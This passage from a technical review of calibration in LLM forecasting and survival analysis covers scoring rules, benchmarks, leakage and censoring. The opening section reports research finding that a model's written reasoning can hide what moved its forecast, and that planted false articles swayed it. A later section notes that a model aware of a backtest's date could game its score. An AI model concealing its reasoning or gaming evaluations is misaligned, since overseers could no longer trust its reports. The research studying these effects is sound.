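A model's written reasoning may not reveal what influenced its forecast. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and averaged the 8B model's stated probability over three responses. Removing an article moved the average by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated responses to the same prompt.

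They also inserted misleading articles written by Claude Sonnet 4 into the prompts for 489 questions. The model adopted and cited the false evidence on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

Across both experiments, changes in a probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases in which the reasoning had not changed. When the researchers removed articles, the correlation between changes in the reasoning text and changes in the stated probability was only 0.215.

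The experiment supports a narrower claim than the researchers' description of the probe as a lie detector. The stated probability already shows that the forecast has moved, and the probe doesn't identify the article responsible. Some of the movement may be random. If single forecasts on the same question varied with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, chance alone would move more than 460 of the 1,303 averages by over 5 points. Random differences between responses could also move the probe's output and the stated probability together.

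### Uncertainty about the probability itself

A forecaster may state 60% because good evidence puts the chance close to 60%, or because it knows so little that 40% and 80% are also plausible. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, try to distinguish these cases by predicting a range of probabilities. Their method uses Beta distributions, curves over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

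average = α / (α + β)

variance = average × (1 − average) / (α + β + 1).

With α = 30 and β = 20, the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 7 percentage points. With α = 3 and β = 2, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is 20 points. Outcomes alone can't show which curve is better, because each event happens only once and the training loss depends only on the average. The researchers therefore also trained their method on how much human forecasts differed on each question, or on how much the question's market price varied over time.

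The calibrator is a separate language model with 1 billion parameters. It reads the question and another model's stated forecast, but not that model's hidden states, so it also works with closed models. The researchers trained it on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested it on 1,614 later questions from those sites and 3,208 from another site, Kalshi. The table compares its ECE with that of the stated forecasts before and after isotonic regression.

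| Forecasting model and questions | Stated | Recalibrated | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.104 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

Ordinary recalibration removed most of the error on questions from the original sites but made the forecasts worse on Kalshi. Recalibration might therefore have matched the probe in Sarfati and colleagues' main test, but not on the two new sources.

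Dai and colleagues also found that forecasts with a higher predicted variance had larger errors, while models' stated confidence in their forecasts was a noisy predictor of error. Part of the first result follows from the formula, because the variance tends to be highest when the average is near 50%, where even a perfect forecaster has the largest squared errors. A stricter test would compare forecasts with the same average but different variances.

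### Scoring rules in training

All proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but different rules can still produce different forecasting models after limited training. A logarithmic reward, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, puts far more weight on avoiding extreme misses than a Brier reward does. If an event happens, the logarithmic reward is 2.30 higher for a forecast of 10% than for one of 1%, but only 0.18 higher for 60% than for 50%. With a Brier reward, the differences are 0.17 and 0.09.

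Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules on 7,076 questions about news events. They tested each version on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question. Two of the rules belong to the Beta family, whose parameters determine which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

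| Training reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

Four of the rules cut the ECE by about half or more, while the AUROC rose by at most 0.026. The training seems to have improved how the model stated its forecasts more than its ability to tell which events would happen. Beta(8,8) helped calibration the least, perhaps because it scores very low probabilities nearly the same and only 28.5% of the test events happened.

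The smaller differences between rules may be noise, since the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times, small differences in overall performance depended on the run. They used the same number of training steps for every rule, but some versions of the model wrote about seven times as many tokens as others.

### Live benchmarks

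Live tests collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days, starting on 14 September 2026. They later gave these search results to models released before that date. On the 144 questions with a usable outcome, the last forecasts of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.220, compared with 0.176 for the market price. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the events, scored 0.208.

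The average forecast of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market but had about half the market's resolution. Averaging can itself improve calibration, because one model's overconfidence can offset another's underconfidence. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a Brier score of 0.244 and was badly overconfident when it gave events low probabilities. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

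Calibration was much worse on share prices. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models predicted whether a share would fall, rise or stay about level over five days, and their ECEs ranged from 0.209 to 0.361. A specialised model, Laya-Fin, had an ECE of 0.057, but its forecasts stayed close to the base rates and were no better than the reference forecast (a Brier skill of 0.000).

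By overall score, the best AI forecasters are now close to the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. On ForecastBench, several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

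These scores combine calibration with resolution, and some systems have access to market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but a model that copies a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated without adding any information.

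### Leaks from the future

Because live tests take time, researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Information from after the supposed forecast date can leak into a backtest in several ways. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026. They also warn that a model may know about events after its official training cutoff, and that search engines can return pages updated after their listed date.

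Tao and colleagues measured the search problem by repeating searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with filters that were supposed to exclude later pages. Depending on the search service, the results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with filtered results from the service that leaked the most, compared with 0.224 with results saved before the outcomes were known.

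Leaks through training data are harder to measure. A common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a similar comparison to five models using only events after their cutoffs, which the models couldn't have memorised. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later periods, so lower scores on later events don't prove leakage.

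Even partial memory has a large effect. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is the strength of the leak. The squared error falls by a share w(2 − w), so a leak of strength 0.5 removes 75% of it. Suppose an honest model gives 40% to 100 events, and 40 of them happen. With w = 0.5, the forecasts become 70% for the 40 events that happen and 20% for the 60 that don't. The Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.06, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.24, because every event at 70% happens and none at 20% does. In an overconfident model, the same leak could partly cancel the overconfidence and make its calibration look better than it is.

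To test their methods, the researchers trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes for only one copy. The methods detected the planted leak, whose effect grew with the number of documents that revealed each outcome. Among commercial models, the only sign of leakage they found was that GPT-5.5's advantage over related models' real-time forecasts was 0.078 Brier points larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it. They found no significant jump at the cutoffs of several other models, but their tests could have missed smaller leaks.

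Leakage could also change what a forecasting probe detects. If a news article reports the outcome, or the model remembers it from training, the probe may only detect that the model has found or recalled the answer, as it would on a quiz. In Sarfati and colleagues' tests, Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time otherwise. That gap isn't necessarily due to leakage, because an article can mention the eventual winner as one of several candidates without reporting the outcome.

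## How is calibration measured at a fixed date when some outcomes are unknown?

To measure calibration at a fixed date, such as 12 months after a forecast, researchers use the cases they followed to estimate what happened to those they lost. They either compute a Kaplan-Meier estimate or give extra weight to the outcomes they observed. Both methods assume that the lost cases turned out much like similar cases that stayed. Counting unknown outcomes as "no" makes the event look too rare, and discarding them makes it look too common. Discarding them also biases tests of forecasting models, because a question such as "Will it happen by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

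### Event times and censoring

The methods come from survival analysis. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) sets out the standard framework. Each case has an event time T, such as when a customer cancels a subscription, and a censoring time C, when observation would stop. Researchers see only whichever comes first. If observation stops first, the case is right-censored, and they know only that the event had not happened by then. Both times need a clear starting point, which for a forecast is the date it was made.

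The survival curve gives, for each time t, the probability that the event has not happened by t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t).

The survival function S(t) is the probability that an event has not happened by month t. It starts at 1 and never rises. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance of happening within 12 months is claiming that S(12) = 0.7. This is one point on the curve, and checking the whole curve requires other tests.

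The usual assumption is that T and C are independent given what is known about the case. For example, patients who leave a study at month 5 must have the same prospects as patients of the same age and diagnosis who stay. This is plausible if they left because the study ended, but not if they left because they were getting worse.

### Ten forecasts with four dropouts

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten cases a 30% chance of the event within 12 months. One case has the event at month 3 and another at month 8, four drop out at month 5, and four reach month 12 without the event.

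Counting the dropouts as "no" gives 2/10, or 20%. This is likely too low, because some of the four may have had the event after month 5.

Discarding the dropouts gives 2/6, or 33%. This tends to be too high, because a case with a short observation period stays in the data only if its event comes early. The case with the event at month 3 counts as a "yes" even if it would have dropped out at month 5, while the four that dropped out without an event are removed. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describe the same bias in models trained only on observed event times, which generally underestimate how long events take. A liver cancer study, *A Multi-Gene Signature Associated with 1-Year Survival*, still leaves patients censored before the evaluation date out of its calibration curves.

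Kaplan and Meier's method, published in 1958, uses each case for as long as it is under observation. At each event time, it takes the number of events d and the number of cases n still under observation just before, and multiplies the shares that got through:

S(t) = Π (1 − d/n), over all event times up to t.

At month 3, one of ten cases has the event, so 9/10 remain event-free. By month 8, only five cases are still being followed, because four others have dropped out. One of the five has the event at month 8, so 4/5 remain event-free. The survival estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated chance of the event is 28%.

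Estimating how many of the dropouts would have had the event gives the same figure. Of the five cases that stayed after month 5, one had the event. If the four dropouts had the same one-in-five chance, they would have added 0.8 events on average, for a total of 2.8 in ten.

By this estimate, the forecaster's 30% was 2 percentage points too high. But with only ten cases, the standard error is about 18 points, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and provides little evidence about the forecaster's calibration.

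### A Brier score for censored outcomes

A Brier score requires an outcome for each forecast, but the dropouts have no known outcome. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting addresses this by giving each observed outcome a weight equal to one divided by the probability of still being under observation at that point.

That probability, G, comes from a Kaplan-Meier estimate with the roles reversed, so that dropping out is the event. Nobody drops out before month 5, so G is 1 at month 3 and the first outcome event has a weight of 1. At month 5, four of the nine remaining cases drop out, so G falls to 5/9. The second outcome event and the four cases that reach month 12 each have a weight of 9/5, or 1.8, which counts the case itself plus 0.8 of a case that dropped out.

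The weights add up to 1 + 5 × 1.8 = 10, and the two events have a combined weight of 2.8, which again gives 28%. The results agree because a Kaplan-Meier estimate at a fixed time can always be written as a weighted average of this kind, as van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data*.

The squared error of a 30% forecast is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the Brier score is

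(2.8 × 0.49 + 7.2 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.202.

| Treatment of the dropouts | Estimated chance of the event | Brier score of the 30% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 20% | 0.170 |
| Discard | 33% | 0.223 |
| Kaplan-Meier, or weighting | 28% | 0.202 |

Graf et al. (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, introduced this score. Write pᵢ for the forecast probability that case i has the event by time t, and Yᵢ for the time when its event occurred or its observation stopped. Then

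BS(t) = (1/N) × [ Σ (1 − pᵢ)² / G(Yᵢ) + Σ pᵢ² / G(t) ].

The first sum covers cases whose event was observed by t, and the second covers cases still under observation at t that have not had the event. Cases censored before t appear in neither sum but still count toward N. For a case with an event, G is the probability of being under observation just before the event.

*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows why the weights correct for censoring. If researchers have a 5/9 chance of observing an event at month 8 and give each observed event a weight of 9/5, its average contribution is the same as it would be without censoring. The expected score is therefore the average squared distance between the forecast and true probabilities, plus a term that the forecasts don't affect. Forecasting the true probabilities still gives the best score on average, provided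 that G is correct and never reaches zero.

Researchers have to estimate G, and the score can depend heavily on how they do it. If G is close to zero for some cases, a few large weights can dominate the result. Kvamme and Borgan therefore cap the weights in some of their tests. With a cap of 100, no case can count as more than 100 cases. Capping makes the score more stable but slightly biased.

For forecasts that cover a range of dates, the integrated Brier score averages BS(t) over time:

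IBS = 1 / (b − a) × ∫ BS(t) dt, from t = a to t = b.

Suppose the forecaster's probability in the example rises steadily from 0% at the start to 30% at month 12. The integrated score is 0.11 over the full year but 0.17 over the last six months. The full-year score is lower because it includes the early months, when hardly any events have happened and a low probability scores well. Integrated scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same period.

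Survival studies often report a concordance index instead, which measures how well a model predicts the order of events. Like AUROC, it does not measure calibration. Rossi, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cox Models*, tested eight methods on six datasets and found that models with good concordance usually also had good Brier scores. The exception was a neural network called DeepHit, which had the worst Brier score on all but one dataset.

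### Calibration curves at a fixed date

A reliability diagram for censored data needs an observed share of events at each level of predicted probability. According to *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren, 2020), the most common method is to sort cases into groups by predicted probability, often ten of equal size, and compute a Kaplan-Meier estimate within each. The ten cases above would form a single point, at (0.30, 0.28). As with ECE, the choice of groups is arbitrary, and grouping loses precision.

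A smoothed curve avoids dividing cases into groups. Austin and colleagues describe two methods for fitting one. The first uses a Cox model, which relates a case's characteristics to its hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among cases that haven't yet had it. The only characteristic used here is the predicted probability p, entered as a flexible function of log(−log(1 − p)). The fitted model gives an observed probability for every predicted one. This method assumes that the ratio between any two cases' hazards stays constant over time. The second method, a more flexible hazard regression, doesn't need that assumption and came closer to the true curve when the researchers tested prediction models with a missing term.

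The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between each predicted probability and the smoothed curve. It is like ECE with a curve in place of the bins. E50 and E90 are the median and the 90th percentile of the same gaps. In Austin and colleagues' simulations with a correctly specified model, censoring up to 60% of the cases did not affect how well these measures worked, but the censoring was independent of the event.

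Van Klaveren and colleagues smooth the weighted outcomes directly. They give each case with an observed event a value equal to its weight, and every other case a value of 0. In the example, the two events have values of 1 and 1.8 and the other eight cases have 0, so the ten values average 0.28. LOESS, a standard smoothing method, then draws a curve through these values by fitting a separate regression around each predicted probability, with nearby cases counting most.

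This method was tested in simulations based on a trial of 1,800 heart patients, where the predictions were of death within ten years. The simulations used 2,000 samples for each of several kinds of miscalibration, with heavy censoring. The average calibration curve was typically within 0.4 percentage points of the true one, but the largest error at any point was 7.4 points.

Another option is to smooth pseudo-values, which *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* defines for each case as

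N × (estimate from all cases) − (N − 1) × (estimate without this case).

Applied to the chance of the event in the example, this gives 1 for the case with the first event, 1.8 for the case with the second, 0.2 for each dropout and −0.2 for each case that reached month 12. A negative value makes no sense as a probability, but the ten values average 0.28. The 0.2 for each dropout is the one-in-five chance of the event that the Kaplan-Meier method implicitly gives them.

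### Questions that resolve early

A forecasting question is censored if its answer is still unknown when researchers collect the outcomes. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by month 12, and 40 will resolve yes, spread evenly over the year. If researchers collect the outcomes at month 6, they will find 20 questions resolved yes and none resolved no, because nobody can confirm a "no" before the deadline.

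If 40% of the events in the full set happen, a forecaster who gave every question 40% is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if every question resolved so far has resolved "yes", the same forecaster seems to be 60 points too low on the resolved questions and has a Brier score of 0.36 there instead of 0.24. A forecaster who always said 100% would look perfect on the resolved questions.

A Kaplan-Meier estimate from this snapshot can't extend to month 12. It can estimate that 20% of the events happen by month 6, but no question has been observed for longer than that, so G(12) is zero. An evaluator could check the 20% only against forecasts for month 6, and the questions were only about month 12.

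The situation improves if questions start at different times. Suppose another 100 questions of the same kind open six months after the first 100, and the snapshot comes when the first set reaches its 12-month deadline. The first set has 40 yeses and 60 noes, and the second has 20 yeses and 80 unresolved questions. Yeses make up 60 of the 120 resolved questions, or 50%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of a yes is 40%, which is correct. In their first six months, 40 of the 200 questions resolve yes, so the estimated share without a yes, S(6), is 0.8. Of the 80 first-set questions still open at six months, 20 resolve yes in the next six, so S(12) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

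Keeping only the 100 questions whose deadline has passed also gives 40%. Kvamme and Borgan call the corresponding score the administrative Brier score. It excludes any case whose observation period ends before t, even if the event has already happened. This requires knowing when each case's observation period ends, which is easy for forecasting questions because the deadline is part of the question. However, this method doesn't use the 20 early yeses in the second set.

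Paleka and colleagues recommend essentially the same rule for backtests: keep a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early, so anyone who knew the evaluation date could answer them without forecasting. One such question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, PROPHET, the share was at least 10%.

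Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question dated 12 December 2023 that asked whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. It resolved yes on 14 March, so a dataset of questions resolved by the end of March would include it. Without a successful flight by then, the question would still have been open and the dataset would have omitted it.

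Discarding unresolved questions can also bias a comparison between methods. In the example with 200 questions, a probe trained on the 120 resolved questions to predict a yes would give an average probability of about 50%. Recalibrating stated probabilities on the same labels would also bring their average to about 50%. On a test set with the same bias, both methods would look well calibrated, while a model's correct stated probability of 40% would look 10 points too low.

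Kvamme and Borgan found this kind of reversal in data from KKBox, a music streaming service. They predicted when customers would cancel and compared a survival model with classifiers trained after discarding censored customers. At longer times, the classifiers scored better on the Brier score with Kaplan-Meier weights, although the survival model was probably better. The survival model scored better on the administrative score.

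In a simulation where the classifier could tell when each case's observation would end, it got a better weighted score than the true probabilities did. It had learned to assign the event a probability of 1 in any case whose observation would end before t, since such a case counts only if the event happens first. A forecasting model that knows the date of a backtest could likewise improve its score by answering yes to questions with deadlines after that date.

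### How benchmarks treat unresolved questions

*ForecastBench* (2024) includes unresolved prediction-market questions in its score. Until a question resolves, the benchmark uses the squared difference between the model's forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the question resolves, the actual outcome replaces the crowd forecast.

This removes the bias if the crowd is well calibrated. In the first example, 20 of the 80 questions open at month 6 will resolve yes, so a good crowd gives each of them 25%. Adding the 20 known yeses to 80 × 0.25 gives 40, the correct total. But the 40% forecaster's interim score is only 0.09, compared with 0.24 at the end, because measuring distance from the crowd's forecast leaves out most of the randomness in the outcomes. Researchers can therefore use interim scores to compare models on the same questions, but not to compare them with models scored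 on resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model can get an ideal interim score by looking up the crowd's forecast.

Half of the benchmark's questions cannot resolve early because they ask whether a quantity, such as a share price, will be higher on a fixed date than it was on the forecast date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists eight horizons for these questions, from 7 days to ten years. Questions with the longest horizons cannot be scored for years, and results for the same quantity at different dates are not independent.

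Other benchmarks select questions by when they resolved. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) sets the forecast date at 1 July 2026 and includes Polymarket questions that closed after that date and resolved by 16 September. Under this rule, a market with a December deadline could be included only if it resolved early. This may affect some of the benchmark's questions, since their horizons run up to 184 days, more than twice as long as the selection window.

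The timing of forecasts can introduce a similar bias. For one of its datasets, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) collects forecasts on 322 market questions, on five dates between each market's opening and its actual resolution. The prompt gives only the official closing date, so it doesn't directly reveal an early resolution. But a market that resolves after two months contributes five forecasts from those two months, while one that runs for a year contributes about one from the same period. Forecasts made soon after opening therefore come disproportionately from markets that are about to resolve.

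### When censoring depends on the outcome

If cases with a higher risk drop out more often, an estimate that pools all cases is biased. Suppose 100 high-risk cases each have a 50% chance of the event and 100 low-risk cases each have a 10% chance, with all events after month 5. Half of the high-risk cases drop out at month 5. Of the 150 cases that remain, 35 have the event, so the pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate is 23%, although the true figure is 30%. Estimating each group separately gives 50% and 10%, which average to 30%. Giving each remaining high-risk case double weight also produces 30%.

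Van Klaveren and colleagues found the same with real patients after adding artificial censoring that rose with age. When they ignored this pattern, the estimated risk of death was inaccurate for the youngest and oldest patients, but modelling censoring as a function of age removed most of the error. Chen warns that estimating how censoring depends on a case's characteristics can be as hard as predicting the event itself. If researchers ignore a real dependence, honest probabilities may no longer get the best weighted Brier score on average.

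None of these corrections works if whether a question drops out depends on something the researchers can't see. For example, a forecasting site might cancel questions whose outcome is disputed, and disputes may be most common when something close to the event has happened. The cancelled questions would then have resolved "yes" more often than similar questions that stayed open, and researchers couldn't detect this from the remaining data.

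Researchers can still calculate how much the assumption matters. In the example with ten cases, the true share of events is 20% if none of the four dropouts had the event and 60% if all of them did. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 28% assumes the dropouts had the same one-in-five chance of the event as the cases that stayed. If their chance was twice as high, the expected share is 36%, which would make the forecaster's 30% too low rather than too high.

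## How is a whole predicted curve of event times checked?

The main check, D-calibration (short for distribution calibration), compares each event's actual time with the curve predicted for that case. If the curves are right, one event in ten happens while the predicted survival probability is still above 90%, and half happen before the predicted median. Curves can also pass because most cases were censored early, or because every case got the same curve, so a pass means little without other measures.

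### D-calibration step by step

Nobody can check a single person's curve directly, because each event happens only once. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) therefore pools the curves of many patients, using each patient's predicted survival probability at the time of death. For example, one patient died after 12.7 months, when their curve stood at 39.4%, so their value is 0.394. A value near 1 means the patient died early compared with the prediction, and a value near 0 means they died late.

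If the curves are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A patient's value is below 0.3 if they outlive the time at which their curve falls to 30%, which has a 30% chance of happening if the curve is correct. The same holds at every level and for a curve of any shape, so researchers can pool patients whose curves cover weeks with patients whose curves cover years.

The next step is to count the values in ten bins of equal width and compare the counts with a tenth of the total, using Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

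χ² = Σ (O − N/10)² / (N/10),

where O is the number of values in a bin and N the number of cases. If the curves are right, χ² exceeds 16.9 in only about 5% of samples. Haider and colleagues count a p-value of at least 0.05, which corresponds to a χ² of at most 16.9, as a pass.

D-calibration is a different test from calibration at a fixed date. In an example constructed by Haider and colleagues, a model gives four patients a 75% chance of surviving to a certain date and four others a 25% chance. Two patients in each group survive to that date, so both probabilities are off by 25 points. But four of the eight patients die before their predicted median and four die after it, so the model passes D-calibration with two bins. In a second example, a model is exactly right at one date but fails D-calibration.

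### Where a censored case goes

A censored case has no event time, but its value must lie below the predicted survival probability at censoring, S(c). If the curve is right, the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and S(c). Each bin therefore gets a fraction of the case:

fraction = (width of the part of the bin below S(c)) / S(c).

If the predicted survival at censoring is 0.95, the top bin gets 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 of the case and each of the other nine gets 0.1/0.95 = 0.105. If it is 0.25, the two lowest bins get 0.4 each and the third-lowest gets 0.2.

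*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes this as splitting the case uniformly over the later probability intervals. Giving every bin an equal share, as that wording might suggest, produces wrong results. Suppose a correct model predicts 91% survival at month 2 for each of 1,000 cases, and observation stops then. The 90 cases that have already had the event go into the top bin. Under the formula, the 910 censored cases add 10 to the top bin and 100 to each of the others, so every bin holds 100. With equal shares, the top bin would hold 181 and the others 91 each, and the correct model would fail the check.

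### What a pass can hide

Early censoring evens out the bins almost regardless of what the model predicts. If observation stops at the very start, every case adds 0.1 to every bin.

The test is also weak in less extreme cases. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 cases for one month, and a model gives each case a 99% chance of getting through the month without the event. Ten events are expected, but 20 occur. The top bin ends up with 109 cases and the others with 99 each, so χ² is only 0.9. Simply counting the events gives stronger evidence against the model, because if the 99% were right, 20 or more events would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

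Haider and colleagues tested six methods on eight medical datasets. All six passed D-calibration, with p-values of at least 0.757, on two datasets in which 84% and 86% of patients were censored. But one method, a random survival forest, failed a fixed-date test at all five dates on the dataset with 86% censoring. Censoring may not be the only reason for the difference, because the fixed-date test groups patients by predicted risk and can detect errors that cancel out when all patients are pooled.

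Another of the six methods, the Kaplan-Meier curve, passed on all eight datasets with a p-value of 1.000. It is right about the population but gives every patient the same prediction, much as Forecaster A gave every answer 60%.

A small sample can hide a large error, so Haider and colleagues go too far when they say that a patient should believe a predicted curve if the p-value is above 0.05. Suppose 60% of events come before the predicted median, so that the five upper bins hold 12% of the cases each and the five lower bins 8% each. With 100 cases, χ² is 4 and the model passes easily, but with 1,000 cases and the same percentages, χ² is 40 and it clearly fails.

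### Calibration within groups

Errors in different groups can also cancel out. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) illustrates this with six cases from two groups, such as men and women, sorted into three bins. The model looks perfect because each bin holds two cases, but both cases in the top bin come from one group and both in the middle bin come from the other.

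Conditional calibration requires the values to be evenly spread within every group defined by the cases' features, such as older men. The population curve fails this requirement if some groups have events sooner than others. But no method can guarantee conditional calibration from a limited sample without further assumptions. Groups defined by many features may also be too small to test, as with Dawid's exam student.

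Qi and colleagues' method, CiPOT, adjusts a model's curves after training. For a separate set of cases, it computes each curve's value at the time the event happened, then finds the levels that divide these values into equal-sized groups. In an example with three groups, the levels are 0.28 and 0.47, but for calibrated curves they would be 0.33 and 0.67. CiPOT moves every curve's point at 0.28 up to 0.33 and its point at 0.47 up to 0.67, leaving the times unchanged. This doesn't reverse the order of any two cases at a given date, so the model still ranks cases as well as before.

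In tests on 15 datasets, CiPOT improved calibration overall and within groups, but it applies the same correction to every curve. In the six-case example, the pooled values are already evenly spread, so CiPOT would leave the curves unchanged. Its theoretical guarantee for groups holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the original model would converge on the right curves.

### Training a model to be calibrated

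Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021), in *X-CAL*, turn D-calibration into a penalty that a model can reduce during training:

penalty = Σ (share of cases in the bin − width of the bin)².

In the example where the bins hold 12% or 8% of the cases, the penalty is 0.004 for both sample sizes. Unlike a p-value, it measures the size of the error. It still needs to be compared with the penalty expected by chance, because even a perfect model would average 0.009 with 100 uncensored cases and 0.0009 with 1,000.

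Training works by making small changes that lower the loss, but a small change in a curve usually leaves every case in the same bin. Goldstein and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth function. A case with value u belongs to the bin from a to b to the degree

σ(γ(u − a)(b − u)),

where σ is the sigmoid function used in probes and γ is 10,000. A value in the middle of a bin counts almost fully, and a value on the edge counts as half. If a bin is too full, training pushes the values in it towards the nearer edge.

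The penalty can't be the only goal, because the population curve also brings it to zero. The full loss is

−log(likelihood) + λ × penalty,

where the likelihood rewards curves that fit the individual event times, and λ sets the weight on calibration. Goldstein and colleagues report better calibration without a large loss in likelihood or ranking. Qi and colleagues are less favourable, and say that training with a calibration penalty often makes ranking much worse. CiPOT avoids this trade-off by making its correction afterwards.

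### The average curve

A simpler check compares a model's predictions for the whole population with the Kaplan-Meier curve. Chapfuwa, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *Survival Function Matching for Calibrated Time-to-Event Predictions*, plot the two curves together and also train a model to bring them closer. Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *SurvICL*, average the predicted curves and measure the squared gap between that average and the Kaplan-Meier curve over time.

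Alberge and colleagues compared 21 methods on 63 datasets. The Kaplan-Meier curve did best on this measure, with an average rank of 4.3. SurvICL, the model they introduce, had an average rank of 6.0, although it did best overall on the integrated Brier score. As with D-calibration, a method can do well on this measure without using any information about individual cases.

The average predicted curve can also be correct when the individual curves are badly wrong. Suppose half the cases have the event at a constant rate, the other half have it at twice that rate, and a model swaps the two groups' curves. The average is still correct, but D-calibration can detect the error because 16% of the values fall into the bottom bin and 12% into the top one. With 1,000 uncensored cases, χ² is about 65.

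### The concordance index

The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in which the case with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Haider and colleagues give an example of five patients who die at times 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9, with risk scores of 6, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The scores order seven of the ten pairs correctly, so the index is 0.7. Ties count as half, as in AUROC, so the Kaplan-Meier curve, which gives every patient the same prediction, has an index of 0.5.

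With censoring, a pair is comparable only if the earlier of the two times is an observed event. If the second patient had dropped out at time 3 instead of dying, three pairs would no longer be comparable. The scores would order six of the remaining seven correctly, so the index would rise to 0.86 even though the predictions hadn't changed. Uno's version of the index corrects for this using the same kind of censoring weights as the Brier score.

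Like AUROC, the concordance index does not measure calibration. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model could predict twice the true time for every event and have the same index as a model that predicted every time correctly. A single risk score can also hide changes in how patients rank over time, since one patient's curve may start above another's and end below it.

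In a simulation with known event times, Lillelund and colleagues show that a model can rank cases almost as well as before while its predicted probabilities become much less accurate. As they made dropout depend more strongly on the event time, the model's concordance fell only from 0.634 to 0.609, while its integrated Brier score rose from 0.090 to 0.245. In ordinary data, where the event times of people who drop out are unknown, this dependence would also bias the concordance index, the Brier score and D-calibration themselves.

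In a review of 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025, about 72% used measures that didn't match the paper's stated aim, or failed to justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring.

### Scoring predicted event times

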